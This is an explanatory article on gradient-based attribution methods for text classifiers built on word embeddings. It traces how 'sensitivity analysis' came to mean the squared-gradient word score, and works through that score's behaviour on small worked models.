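# Attribution methods for neural networks on word embeddings, and how they differ from sensitivity analysis

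## Word embeddings and what it means to attribute a prediction to words

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a neural network. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, such a method gives every word in a review a score, so a person can check whether the prediction rested on "dull" or on the director's name. Scoring words is harder than it sounds because the network computes with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, rather than with the words themselves. In much of this literature, "sensitivity analysis" means one of the simplest scores, the square of a derivative, although the phrase is older and has several wider meanings.

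### From text to a table of numbers

The first layer of a text network is a lookup. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) describes networks that label the words of a sentence with grammatical and other tags. Every word in a fixed dictionary has an index. In one dictionary of 100,000 words, where rarer words have higher indices, "France" has index 454 and "megabits" has 87,025. The index carries almost no information about the word and is used only to select one column of a large matrix. That column, 50 numbers long in these networks, is the word's embedding. Training adjusts the matrix along with all the other weights.

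*A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) also describes the lookup as an equivalent matrix multiplication. Each word is a very long vector with a 1 at the word's index and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the word's row, because the zeros remove every other row. In this description, the lookup is an ordinary layer of the network, with weights like any other.

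A text of T words becomes a table with T rows and D columns, where D is the length of an embedding. Row t is the embedding of the t-th word, and x_{t,d} is the number in its d-th column. (Some papers use columns for words instead.) A word that occurs twice produces two identical rows. The lookup does not depend on context, so "bank" gets the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and any difference between the two has to come from later layers.

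Large language models begin the same way. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes them as a stack of transformer blocks, the repeated processing units, between an embedding matrix and an "unembedding" matrix that maps vectors back to tokens. Tokens are the units a tokenizer cuts text into, often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. According to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), many models have a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, with one row of the embedding matrix for each. Attribution methods treat each token as they would a word.

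### The target score and its gradient

A classifier outputs a score f_i for each class i. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, where the probability of class i is exp(f_i) divided by the sum of exp(f_j) over all classes j. An attribution method explains a single number, the target score f, which is usually one of the class scores before the softmax.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained why they used the class score rather than the probability. They were generating images that a network would assign strongly to a chosen class, and they noticed that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. For example, if two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 0.73. Lowering the second score to 0 raises that probability to about 0.88,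 though the first score has not changed. Someone looking for evidence for the first class would want to separate a rise in its own score from a fall in the other.

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and researchers still choose different targets to suit their questions. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models, attributes the log-probability of a whole answer option, summed over its tokens, to each token of the question. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose among the score of one particular token, the entire distribution over next tokens, and the model's uncertainty. Because these targets are different quantities, word scores computed for different targets can disagree without either set being wrong.

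Many attribution methods start from the gradient of f. The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_{t,d} is the rate at which f changes when the table entry x_{t,d} changes slightly and all other entries stay fixed. The gradient contains this derivative for every entry, so it has T rows and D columns, like the input.

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient at once. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains the procedure with the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. A forward pass computes and stores the intermediate values: ln(2) is 0.693, the product is 10, sin(5) is −0.959, and y is 11.652. The backward pass starts at y with the value 1 and moves towards the inputs, multiplying by the local derivative at each step. The logarithm and the product each receive 1, and the sine receives −1 because it is subtracted. x₂ affects y through the product, which contributes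 1 × x₁ = 2, and through the sine, which contributes −1 × cos(5), or about −0.284. The derivative of y with respect to x₂ is therefore 1.716. x₁ affects y through the product and the logarithm, which contribute 5 and 1/2, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 5.5.

A single backward pass produced both derivatives, and one pass would also be enough for thousands of inputs. A sentence of 20 words with 300-dimensional embeddings has 6,000 entries. Carrying derivatives forward from the inputs would take 6,000 passes, one per entry, while backpropagation takes one. According to the survey, computing a function together with its gradient takes less than six times as much computation as the function alone, and typically two or three times as much. In the survey's test on a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, while estimating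 the derivatives by changing the variables slightly took nearly 29 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, however, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass.

Training uses the same procedure to compute the derivatives of an error with respect to the weights, which are then adjusted to reduce the error. Attribution keeps the weights fixed and uses derivatives with respect to the input.

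### The attribution problem

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the task formally in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network takes an input x = [x₁, …, x_N] and produces outputs S₁(x), …, S_C(x). For one chosen output S_c, usually the one for the correct class, an attribution method returns N numbers, R₁ to R_N, where R_i is the contribution of feature x_i to S_c. Other papers call these numbers "relevance" or "contribution" scores. They are negative for features that lowered the output.

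For text, N is T times D, because every entry of the embedding table is an input feature. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses separate notation for the score of a single entry x_{t,d} and the score of the entire word x_t.

The definition specifies the form of an attribution but not what "contribution" means. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, narrow it by adding a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of information. They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. On this view, a score makes sense only relative to some baseline. Many methods don't use one, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from methods defining "contribution" differently.

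There are also no known correct attributions to check a method against. If a method gives its highest score to the director's name in a film review, the network may have learned to rely on names, or the method may be wrong. Sundararajan and his co-authors found these two kinds of error hard to tell apart by experiment, and chose to argue from properties that any good method should have. Attribution is still worth attempting for practical reasons. In *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Potts suggests that it might reveal, among other things, unwanted biases and weaknesses an adversary could exploit.

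All of this concerns one prediction for one text. An older and larger family of techniques ranks inputs over a whole dataset. Permutation importance, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) covers, shuffles the values of one feature among the examples and measures how much worse the predictions get. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) distinguishes global explanations, which give one list of scores for all instances, from local explanations, which can differ for each instance.

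A feature's importance over a whole dataset can be quite different from its importance for a single prediction. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to recognise points inside a triangle from their two coordinates. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but near two of the triangle's edges the decision depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Both count only along the hypotenuse and at the corners. Their example with iris flowers shows that averaging can hide an effect altogether. One species has smaller petals than *Iris versicolor* and another has larger ones, so the scores for petal size have opposite signs for the two species. The average of these scores could be near zero even though petal size is the most informative measurement.

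The dataset-wide view has an extra problem with text. Petal length is the same measurement for every flower, but the third row of an embedding table holds "good" in one review and "the" in the next. Ranking table entries over thousands of reviews would therefore mean very little. One can average a word's scores over all its occurrences, but that requires scoring each occurrence first.

### What is different about word vectors

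Each input number in a photograph is the brightness of one colour at one point, which a person can see, but the 37th number in the embedding of "good" has no comparable interpretation. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) give word embeddings as an example of a domain that is not interpretable, in contrast to images and texts, and define an explanation as a collection of features from an interpretable domain that contributed to a decision. By that definition, a table of T × D scores is not yet an explanation, and some rule has to pool each word's D scores into one.

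According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a single dimension is unlikely to stand for positive sentiment, even if positive words have similar vectors. More recent evidence suggests that single dimensions are not completely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues randomly rotated the internal vectors of 12 language models, which keeps all distances between vectors but scrambles the individual dimensions. If the dimensions were arbitrary, the rotation should make no difference, but the average correlation between matched dimensions of different models fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25. The original dimensions also tracked people's ratings of the emotional tone of words better than the randomly rotated ones in 9 of the 12 models. However, the best rotation found beat the original dimensions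 by a wide margin in every model. The study also left out the embedding layer, so its results apply to input vectors only by analogy and do not justify assigning a meaning to any particular dimension.

Words are also discrete, while their vectors lie in a continuous space. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) points out that one cannot differentiate with respect to a word, so the gradient can be traced back only as far as the embedding. It measures the effect of a tiny shift in the vector. Slightly brightening a pixel in a photograph produces another photograph, but slightly shifting the vector for "good" generally produces a vector that matches no word. Larger shifts have a similar problem. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, note that points on the straight line between a word's vector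 and a reference vector can lie far from every real word. The network was not trained on such points, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it handles language.

Attribution often involves comparing a word with a baseline that represents its absence. For images, a black picture works well enough because it is a valid picture with no objects in it. The obvious counterpart for text is a vector of zeros. Sundararajan et al. concede that this "does not correspond to a valid input", but they recommend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Others use a padding token, a dummy word that fills empty positions. This token does appear in training, but it has its own learned vector and may not be neutral.

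### Two small models

We can work through every method by hand using a vocabulary of three words with two-dimensional embeddings. The weight vector is w = (2, −1), and the output is the score for "positive review".

| Word | Embedding e | w·e |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1.5, −0.5) | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| film | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |
| dull | (−1, 1) | −2 − 1 = −3 |

Model A sums w·e over the words in the text. For "good film dull", the input is a table of three rows and two columns, and the output is 3.5 + 0 − 3 = 0.5. Real networks also commonly combine word vectors by adding them, as the 2015 primer notes. The vector for "film" is not zero, but it adds nothing to the total. The individual numbers in the embeddings also have no meaning on their own, because rotating w and all three word vectors by the same angle changes the entries of the table but leaves Model A's score for every text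 the same.

Model B computes the same sum s and caps it at 1, so its output is min(s, 1). This is a text version of a one-variable function, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), that Sundararajan and his co-authors use to test attribution methods and that Potts works through for his students. The function equals 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Real text networks contain similar layers. For example, the 2011 tagging networks use a function that limits values to between −1 and 1.

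For "good good film", the sum is 3.5 + 3.5 + 0 = 7 and Model B returns 1. It also returns 1 for "good film", whose sum is 3.5. In Model A, each word's share is its term in the sum. In Model B, either "good" would have been enough without the other, and the formula alone does not determine whether each deserves half the credit or none.

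## How "sensitivity analysis" became a name for scoring input features

Engineers and statisticians used the phrase "sensitivity analysis" long before anyone tried to explain a text classifier. The preface to *Proceedings SAMO 1998 Venice* (1998), from one of the field's conferences, broadly defines it as the effort to understand "how a model behaves in response to changes in its inputs". The model may describe a river, a power plant or an economy. The definition does not specify how large the changes should be or how to measure the response, and researchers in different fields made different choices.

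### Local and global analysis

*Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) traces sensitivity analysis to the statistical design of experiments. The field took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers made it practical to run a model many times. Its methods are now scattered across many disciplines, and the European Union requires sensitivity analysis for policy assessment.

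Local sensitivity analysis examines a single point in the input space. An analyst changes one input slightly and holds the others fixed, which in the limit gives a partial derivative. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their possible ranges. It has no agreed definition, and its methods differ considerably.

The Sobol index, from 1990, is the share of the output's variance that comes from one input. For an output Y and an input X_i, it is Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y). To compute it, one fixes the input at some value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average varies as the fixed value changes. Suppose Y = 2a + b, where a and b vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The index is 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b. If b varies between 0 and 10 instead, the derivatives are still 2 and 1, but the indices become about 0.04 and 0.96,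 because a Sobol index, unlike a derivative, depends on how much each input varies in practice.

Some inputs matter only in combination. If Y = ab and both inputs vary evenly between −1 and 1, each input's Sobol index is 0, because averaging over one input cancels the effect of the other. The total-effect index also counts combinations, and it equals 1 for both inputs. Estimating these indices can take thousands of model runs.

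The Morris method, from 1991, takes much less computation. It runs the model at a starting point, changes one input by a step and runs the model again, then changes the next input from there, continuing until every input has changed once. With 20 inputs, such a path takes 21 runs. Averaging the size of the output changes for each input over several paths gives a rough ranking, which analysts often use to discard unimportant inputs before computing Sobol indices. The method uses several paths because changing one input at a time from a single starting point explores very little of the input space. With five inputs, the region that such changes span fills less than 1% of that space.

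### Ranking the inputs of a neural network

Local sensitivity analysis suited neural networks well because backpropagation already computes the derivatives. Engelbrecht's 1999 doctoral thesis, *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, surveys the previous decade's work. Engelbrecht starts from a Taylor expansion, in which a small change Δθ in a parameter θ changes a function P by approximately P′(θ)Δθ. He then defines sensitivity analysis as calculating these derivatives and using them to draw conclusions about the function. This definition is much narrower than the one in the Venice volume of the year before.

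In this literature, a "parameter" could be a weight, a hidden unit or an input. Some researchers used the derivatives to choose training examples, locate the boundaries between classes or check whether a network would still work despite small hardware errors. Others used them to find out which inputs mattered. One group looked for the psychiatric measurements with the most influence on patients' short-term outcomes, and another looked for the causes of lost electricity production in a nuclear power plant.

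Zurada (1994), *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, shows how such a ranking worked. This progress report on modeling chip production includes a conference paper by Zurada, Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete on deleting unnecessary inputs. For a trained network with inputs x_i and outputs o_k, they compute the derivative ∂o_k/∂x_i for every input-output pair. Each training example produces a different table of derivatives, even though the weights stay the same, because the slopes of the units' activation functions depend on the example.

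The three researchers therefore proposed three ways to combine the tables: a mean-square average, an average of absolute values, and a maximum over all examples. A plain average would let positive and negative derivatives cancel. With the maximum, an input that matters in only a few examples still gets a high score, but a few noisy examples can also make a useless input look important. After putting the inputs on a common scale, the researchers took each input's largest score over the outputs, sorted the inputs by that score, and looked for the widest gap between neighboring scores. They deleted the inputs below the gap and retrained the network.

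They tried this on 81 artificial examples with four inputs, one of which did not affect the outputs. They identified that input from the derivatives, and the network without it reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When they deleted a useful input instead, the error stayed at about 0.25 per example, against a target of 0.001. A harder test had 20 inputs and 500 noisy examples. Seven inputs affected the outputs, two of them only weakly, and those two ranked below some inputs that had no effect. The researchers considered this acceptable because the network could reach the accuracy they had set without such weak inputs.

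In *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis*, Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada (1995) again computed exact derivatives and called each input's resulting score its "significance". All of this work was local sensitivity analysis, because it used derivatives at single points, but it produced one ranking of the inputs for a whole dataset.

Engelbrecht's thesis also compares these output derivatives with another approach to pruning, which measures how the training error responds to a change. The best-known example is Optimal Brain Damage, from 1990. Training ends near a point where the first derivatives of the error are zero, so this approach needs second derivatives, which take more computation. For the error E = ½(t − o)², with target t and output o, the second derivative with respect to a parameter θ is (∂o/∂θ)² − (t − o) ∂²o/∂θ². If the network fits its training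 data well, t − o is close to zero, leaving approximately the squared output derivative. Engelbrecht concluded that under the usual simplifying assumptions both approaches would prune the same parameters. A squared derivative used for pruning therefore indicates how much the training error would grow, but one used to score a single prediction on a new text does not, because the new text has no target.

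Ecologists called this calculation the "PaD" method, after the partial derivatives it uses. Dimopoulos had already worked with these derivatives in 1995. *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compares seven ways of measuring what each input variable contributes to a network's output. It lists PaD first, followed by a method that uses the network's connection weights. The ecologists called the results "contributions", a word that many later authors reserve for scores that add up to the output.

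### From a dataset to a single prediction

In 2009 Baehrens and colleagues also used the derivative, but without pooling it across data points. They called the gradient of the predicted class probability at one data point the "explanation vector" of that point. They contrasted it with feature selection and pruning network inputs, which they said gave only an "ensemble view".

Baehrens and his co-authors described their proposal as "similar in spirit to sensitivity analysis", mostly comparing it with work in other fields. Statisticians, for example, test how much an estimate changes when they delete one observation, whereas an explanation vector shows what happens when the observation moves slightly. They also cited work on expert systems from 1988, which used sensitivity analysis to explain a conclusion by removing pieces of evidence. The name had therefore been used for explaining single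 cases before 2009, but the earlier work removed evidence rather than taking derivatives.

Zurada and his co-authors had already computed derivatives for each training example, but only as an intermediate step before pooling them. Pooling required squares or absolute values so that positive and negative derivatives would not cancel. Baehrens and his colleagues made the derivatives for a single example the final result, so they could keep the sign, which shows whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the probability.

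The pruning researchers wanted to learn which measurements the task required, so they warned that their averages were meaningful only for a well-trained network. An explanation vector, by contrast, describes what the classifier does, even when the classifier is wrong. Someone who prunes an input can also check the decision by retraining the network and seeing whether it still works. Retraining without a feature cannot confirm an explanation of the original classifier, because it produces a different one.

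An experiment on chemical compounds shows what explaining single predictions can add. Baehrens and his co-authors trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They then computed gradients, which they called explanation vectors, for 4,512 other compounds. When they averaged the gradients over all these test compounds, nine of the ten substructures that chemists already associated with mutations ranked near the top. Five substructures known to counteract such effects ranked near the bottom, with an average rank of 138.

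Epoxides, a type of small ring, were among the harmful substructures. The gradient for this feature was positive in almost all the non-steroid compounds with an epoxide, as expected, but just below zero in almost all the steroids with one. This agrees with a 1983 finding that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides. A chemist who relied on the overall ranking when developing a steroid would have avoided epoxides unnecessarily.

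### Saliency maps and the Berlin usage

Two papers on image classifiers from late 2013 show how unsettled the vocabulary was. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, published in November, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image, recorded how the network's output changed, and called this "a sensitivity analysis of the classifier output". In December, Simonyan and colleagues published a method based on derivatives. They called the result a "class saliency map" and did not use the phrase "sensitivity analysis".

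To make a saliency map, they computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel's three colour values, took absolute values, and kept the largest for each pixel. They justified this with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is approximately linear close to a given image, with the derivatives as its weights. They added that the derivative shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, which describes sensitivity without using the word. They also acknowledged that Baehrens and his colleagues had used a similar technique.

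The word "saliency" fitted because Simonyan and his co-authors wanted to use the map to find objects. They expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and used them as a starting point for separating it from the background. In a 2013 competition for locating objects, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on object locations, while they had used only image labels.

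Samek, Binder and colleagues then used the phrase "sensitivity analysis" for the derivative in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They introduced sensitivity analysis as a well-known tool, cited Baehrens and his co-authors for it, and wrote that Simonyan and his colleagues had used it to compute saliency maps. Klaus-Robert Müller in Berlin co-authored both the 2015 paper and the 2009 paper on explanation vectors.

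The name "sensitivity analysis" helped Samek and his co-authors distinguish derivatives from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output value back through the network until every pixel has a share of it. They wrote that "in a strict sense partial derivatives do not explain a classifier's decision". They wanted to know which parts of an image had counted as evidence for a car, whereas a derivative measures sensitivity to change, showing which changes to the image would raise or lower the network's score for "car".

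"Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned" tested the methods by replacing image regions with random values, starting with the highest-scoring regions, and measuring how quickly the class score fell. LRP did better than sensitivity analysis on all three image collections. All five authors had helped develop LRP, but they also gave a reason why derivatives might do badly on this test. A gradient points in one particular direction of change, while random replacement changes pixels in any direction. The result supports LRP as a way of finding regions the network depends on, but it is weaker evidence about whether the derivatives measured sensitivity correctly.

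Two tutorials from 2017 helped establish the usage. Montavon and colleagues put the squared gradient under the heading "Sensitivity Analysis" and connected it with the older literature by mentioning its earlier use in medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and the prediction of mutations. Samek, Wiegand and Müller, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, shortened the name to "SA" and illustrated a problem with the method using a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would reveal more of the bird and probably raise the score for "rooster", so these pixels could receive high sensitivity scores without being evidence for a rooster. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove it, because a derivative describes the effect of tiny changes and revealing a hidden bird would take large ones.

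The formula varied from paper to paper. The 2015 comparison combined the three colour derivatives of a pixel by taking either their largest absolute value or the square root of the sum of their squares. Montavon and his co-authors squared each derivative, and the other 2017 tutorial used its absolute value. Squares and absolute values rank single numbers the same way, but the rankings can differ when several numbers are combined into one score for a pixel or a word.

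All of these versions discard the sign that Baehrens and his colleagues had kept. The Berlin researchers wanted to know whether a region is evidence for or against the prediction, but Samek and colleagues pointed out that the sign shows in which direction to change a colour and does not directly answer that question.

The same researchers later used the name in work on text. The 2017 tutorial by Samek, Wiegand and Müller compares "SA" with LRP on a document classifier that uses word embeddings, and Leila Arras made similar comparisons for recurrent networks with Montavon, Müller and Samek. Later papers also call the score "gradient", "gradient sensitivity" or "gradient-based sensitivity analysis". The last of these is the most informative because it specifies the kind of sensitivity analysis. "Squared-gradient sensitivity" is more exact when the score is the squared gradient.

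### The inclusive usage

In a 2023 position paper, Scholbeck and his co-authors argue for a much broader use of "sensitivity analysis", in which interpreting machine-learning models can be seen as sensitivity analysis applied to machine learning. They describe machine learning as a chain of functions. A tuning procedure selects the training settings, a learner turns data and settings into a model, and an explanation method turns the model and some data into an explanation. Any study of how the output of one of these functions depends on its inputs then counts as sensitivity analysis, whether the input is a pixel, a word or a learning rate. Simonyan's saliency maps and the coefficients of a linear regression are two of many examples.

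Sobol indices rely on splitting a function into terms for single inputs and for combinations of inputs, an approach that goes back to work by Hoeffding in 1948. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers later redeveloped this approach under the name "partial dependence", and that many people who use related techniques today do not know where they came from. They also argue that machine learning could benefit from established routines in sensitivity analysis that it has largely ignored, such as screening inputs with the Morris method before running heavier computations.

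They do not claim to cover every interpretation of a model, and they discuss why the older methods are difficult to transfer to machine learning. Sensitivity analysts often work with models built on physical laws, which give reasonable answers for almost any combination of inputs. A machine-learning model is trained only on the combinations in its data, and its outputs for other combinations may not reflect anything real. A Sobol index computed over the whole range of every word-embedding dimension would mostly describe how the network handles vectors that match no word.

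*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, August 2026) also uses the phrase broadly, but for a different reason. It classes earlier techniques for scoring features as "variants of sensitivity analysis" because they all treat a feature as important if altering it changes the output a lot. These techniques include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of an input, and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. They also include gradient methods such as integrated gradients, whose scores add up to a difference between two outputs.

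Their own method learns from a collection of existing predictions, without altering any inputs, how much each feature's value helps to predict the model's output. This makes it usable with commercial language models that can only be accessed through paid queries. By default, SHAP needs 500 additional queries to explain one prediction and LIME needs 5,000.

The two approaches can disagree even about the direction of an effect. For one 30-year-old in a diabetes dataset, Rule of Thumb scored the person's age as lowering the predicted risk, and SHAP scored it as raising the risk. They differ because Rule of Thumb scores what we can infer from knowing that someone is 30, while SHAP scores the effect of changing the age in the model's input from an average value to 30.

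Like the Berlin researchers, Rawal and his colleagues use "sensitivity analysis" for the methods they want to improve on, and define the term to exclude their own method. But Rawal and his colleagues include integrated gradients, which Samek and Montavon's distinction would exclude because it divides up a difference in output. The broader usage helps in tracing where methods came from and spotting assumptions they share. It is less helpful in a table of experimental results, where readers need to know whether "SA" means a squared gradient, an occlusion test or something else.

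### Related terms and the senses compared

"Sensitivity" is also the name of an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. It requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Sensitivity analysis in the narrow sense, which scores features by their squared gradients, violates this axiom wherever the output has become flat. Ancona and colleagues use "Sensitivity-n" for a different property, that the scores of any n features add up to the change in output caused by removing those features.

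"Local" and "global" are similarly ambiguous. In the older discipline, "local" refers to one point and "global" to the whole input range. Writers on explanation usually use "local" for one prediction and "global" for the model's behaviour over a dataset. In their 2015 paper, Samek and his co-authors call sensitivity heatmaps "local" and write that LRP "globally explains" a decision, although both heatmaps concern a single image and so are local in the usual sense. By "global" they mean that the scores account for the entire output value rather than for its response to small changes. Ancona and his co-authors make a related distinction between local and global attribution.

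| Term | Who uses it | What varies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global sensitivity analysis | Modellers in engineering, environmental science and other fields | All inputs, over their whole ranges | Share of output variance (Sobol) or average change per step (Morris) |
| Local sensitivity analysis | The same fields | One input, slightly, around one point | Partial derivative |
| Sensitivity analysis for ranking inputs | Zurada; Engelbrecht and colleagues; Gevrey and colleagues, as "PaD" | Each input, slightly, at every example in a dataset | Derivatives pooled over the dataset |
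| Explanation vector | Baehrens and colleagues | Each feature, slightly, at one example | Derivative of the class probability, with its sign |
| Class saliency map | Simonyan and colleagues | Each pixel, slightly, in one image | Absolute derivative of the class score |
| Sensitivity analysis, narrow sense | Samek and colleagues; Montavon and colleagues | Each input variable, slightly, at one example | Magnitude or square of the derivative |
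| Sensitivity analysis by occlusion | Zeiler and Fergus | Parts of one image, by covering them | Change in the classifier's output |
| Sensitivity analysis, inclusive sense | Scholbeck and colleagues; Rawal and colleagues | Features; for Scholbeck, also training settings | Any effect on predictions; for Scholbeck, also on model performance |
| Sensitivity (axiom) | Sundararajan and colleagues | One feature, between baseline and input | Whether the feature's score is non-zero when the output changes |
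| Sensitivity-n | Ancona and colleagues | Any n features, by removing them | Whether their scores add up to the change in output |

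## The squared gradient as a score for words

Arras and her co-authors brought squared-gradient sensitivity to word embeddings. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, scored the words of newsgroup posts for a convolutional network that sorts posts into twenty topics. Each post had up to 400 words, and each word had a 300-dimensional embedding. The calculation has four steps:

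1. Choose the target score f, such as the score for "medicine" before the softmax.
2. Run the network forward on the text, then run one backward pass from f to the embedding table. This gives a derivative ∂f/∂x_{t,d} for every entry.
3. Square each derivative.
4. Add the squares within each word's row.

The score of the t-th word is therefore

R_t = Σ_d (∂f/∂x_{t,d})² = ‖∇_{x_t} f‖²,

the squared length of the word's own gradient. For a 400-word post, the third step produces 120,000 numbers and the fourth reduces them to 400. Other researchers pool the derivatives with different norms.

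The first step can use the gradient of either the class score or the probability. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) mentions an argument for the probability, which also reflects how a class compares with the others, but adds that nobody seemed to have measured the effect of this choice. We can work out part of the effect for the paper's own classifiers, which turn a single score f into a probability p with a sigmoid function. The derivative of p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of f. This factor is the same for every word in a text, so the ranking of the words stays the same, but their squared-gradient scores shrink as the network becomes more certain. At p = 0.99 they are about ten thousand times smaller than the scores computed from f. With a softmax over several classes, the gradient of the probability also depends on the gradients of the other class scores, so the ranking can change.

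### What the scores measure

The word scores add up to ‖∇f‖², the squared length of the whole gradient, not to the output f. In Model A, the gradient for every word is w = (2, −1), so "good", "film" and "dull" each score 4 + 1 = 5. The scores for "good film dull" add up to 15, while the output is 0.5. Adding a second "film" raises the total to 20 but leaves the output at 0.5.

The length of a word's gradient is the fastest rate at which f can change as that word's vector moves. In Model A, moving any word's vector by a small distance changes f by at most √5, or about 2.24, times that distance. A high score marks a word whose vector would need only a small shift to change the output, whether or not the word contributed much to the output.

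Montavon and colleagues explain the difference with two questions about a picture of a car. Sensitivity scores are used to answer the first, "what makes this image more/less a car?" The second, more basic question is what makes it a car. In the rooster photograph that Samek and colleagues use, the flowers matter only for the first kind of question. The same is true of "film" in the text "good film". It contributes nothing to Model A's output of 3.5, but its sensitivity score is as high as that of "good" because shifting its vector would change the output just as quickly.

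### Why the score has no sign

Squares cannot be negative, so the score does not show whether a word supports the prediction. Keeping the signs of the derivatives would not solve this, because a word has D derivatives and each sign refers to one embedding dimension. Adding the derivatives without squaring them would give 2 − 1 = 1 for every word in Model A, including "dull". If we rotate w and all the embeddings by 180 degrees, this sum becomes −1, although every prediction stays the same and the squared length is still 5. To get a sign for the whole word, we have to compare the gradient with something else, such as the word's own embedding or the embedding of a replacement.

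Arras and colleagues found that, in one newsgroup post about space, LRP gave the word "ride" a strongly negative score for topics other than motorcycles, while the squared gradient gave it a mildly positive one.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, saw the same problem with a recurrent network that rates sentences from film reviews. The squared gradient picked out words with strong meanings but did not separate praise from criticism. When they explained the class "very negative", words of praise such as "thrilling" received fairly high scores. Across all 2,210 test sentences, the ten highest-scoring words for "very positive" included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". The lowest-scoring words were mostly grammatical ones such as "into" and "that".

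### Summed embeddings and word counts

Any linear model on summed embeddings gives every word the same score, as Model A does, regardless of vocabulary size. For f = v·(x₁ + … + x_T) + b, the derivative with respect to each word's vector is v, so every word scores ‖v‖². If the model averages the embeddings instead, the derivative is v/T and every word scores ‖v‖²/T², which depends on the length of the text but not on the word.

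Adding nonlinear layers after the sum still gives every word the same gradient. If f = g(x₁ + … + x_T) for any differentiable function g, then by the chain rule the gradient for each word is the gradient of g at the sum. Scores can differ only if the network processes the words in different ways before combining them. The newsgroup network does this with 800 filters, each of which responds to pairs of neighbouring words. For each filter, only the highest response in the text passes to the next layer, so a word that belongs to none of the pairs producing these responses has a gradient of exactly zero.

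Some models used in practice average their word embeddings. In *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021) trained a classifier to recognise bad Yelp reviews from the average of each review's 300-dimensional word vectors. The squared gradient would give every word in a review the same score. They instead removed words one at a time and recorded the change in the predicted probability. "Mediocre", "pathetic" and "lackluster" scored highest.

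The squared gradient behaves differently when the inputs are word counts. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) also trained a linear classifier on TF-IDF values, which are word counts weighted so that words found in many documents count for less. This classifier had one input for each of 70,631 words and was about as accurate as the convolutional network. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the squared gradient for word i is its squared weight, w_i². Words can now have different scores, but each word has the same score in every document, however often it occurs there and even if it doesn't occur at all.

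We can also write Model A as a function of word counts. Its output is 3.5 times the count of "good", plus 0 times the count of "film", minus 3 times the count of "dull". The squared derivatives with respect to the counts are 12.25, 0 and 9. The model still gives the same output for every text, but the scores have changed from 5, 5 and 5 because we differentiated with respect to different variables. A squared gradient therefore depends on how we describe the input as well as on what the model computes.

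### Saturation

In Model B, which caps the sum at 1, the text "good film" has a sum of 3.5 and an output of 1. A small shift in either vector leaves the sum above 1, so the gradient is zero and both words score 0. The same happens with "good good film". If we replace "film" with the negative word "dull", the sum falls to 0.5, below the cap, so the score of "good" rises from 0 to 5, and "dull" also scores 5.

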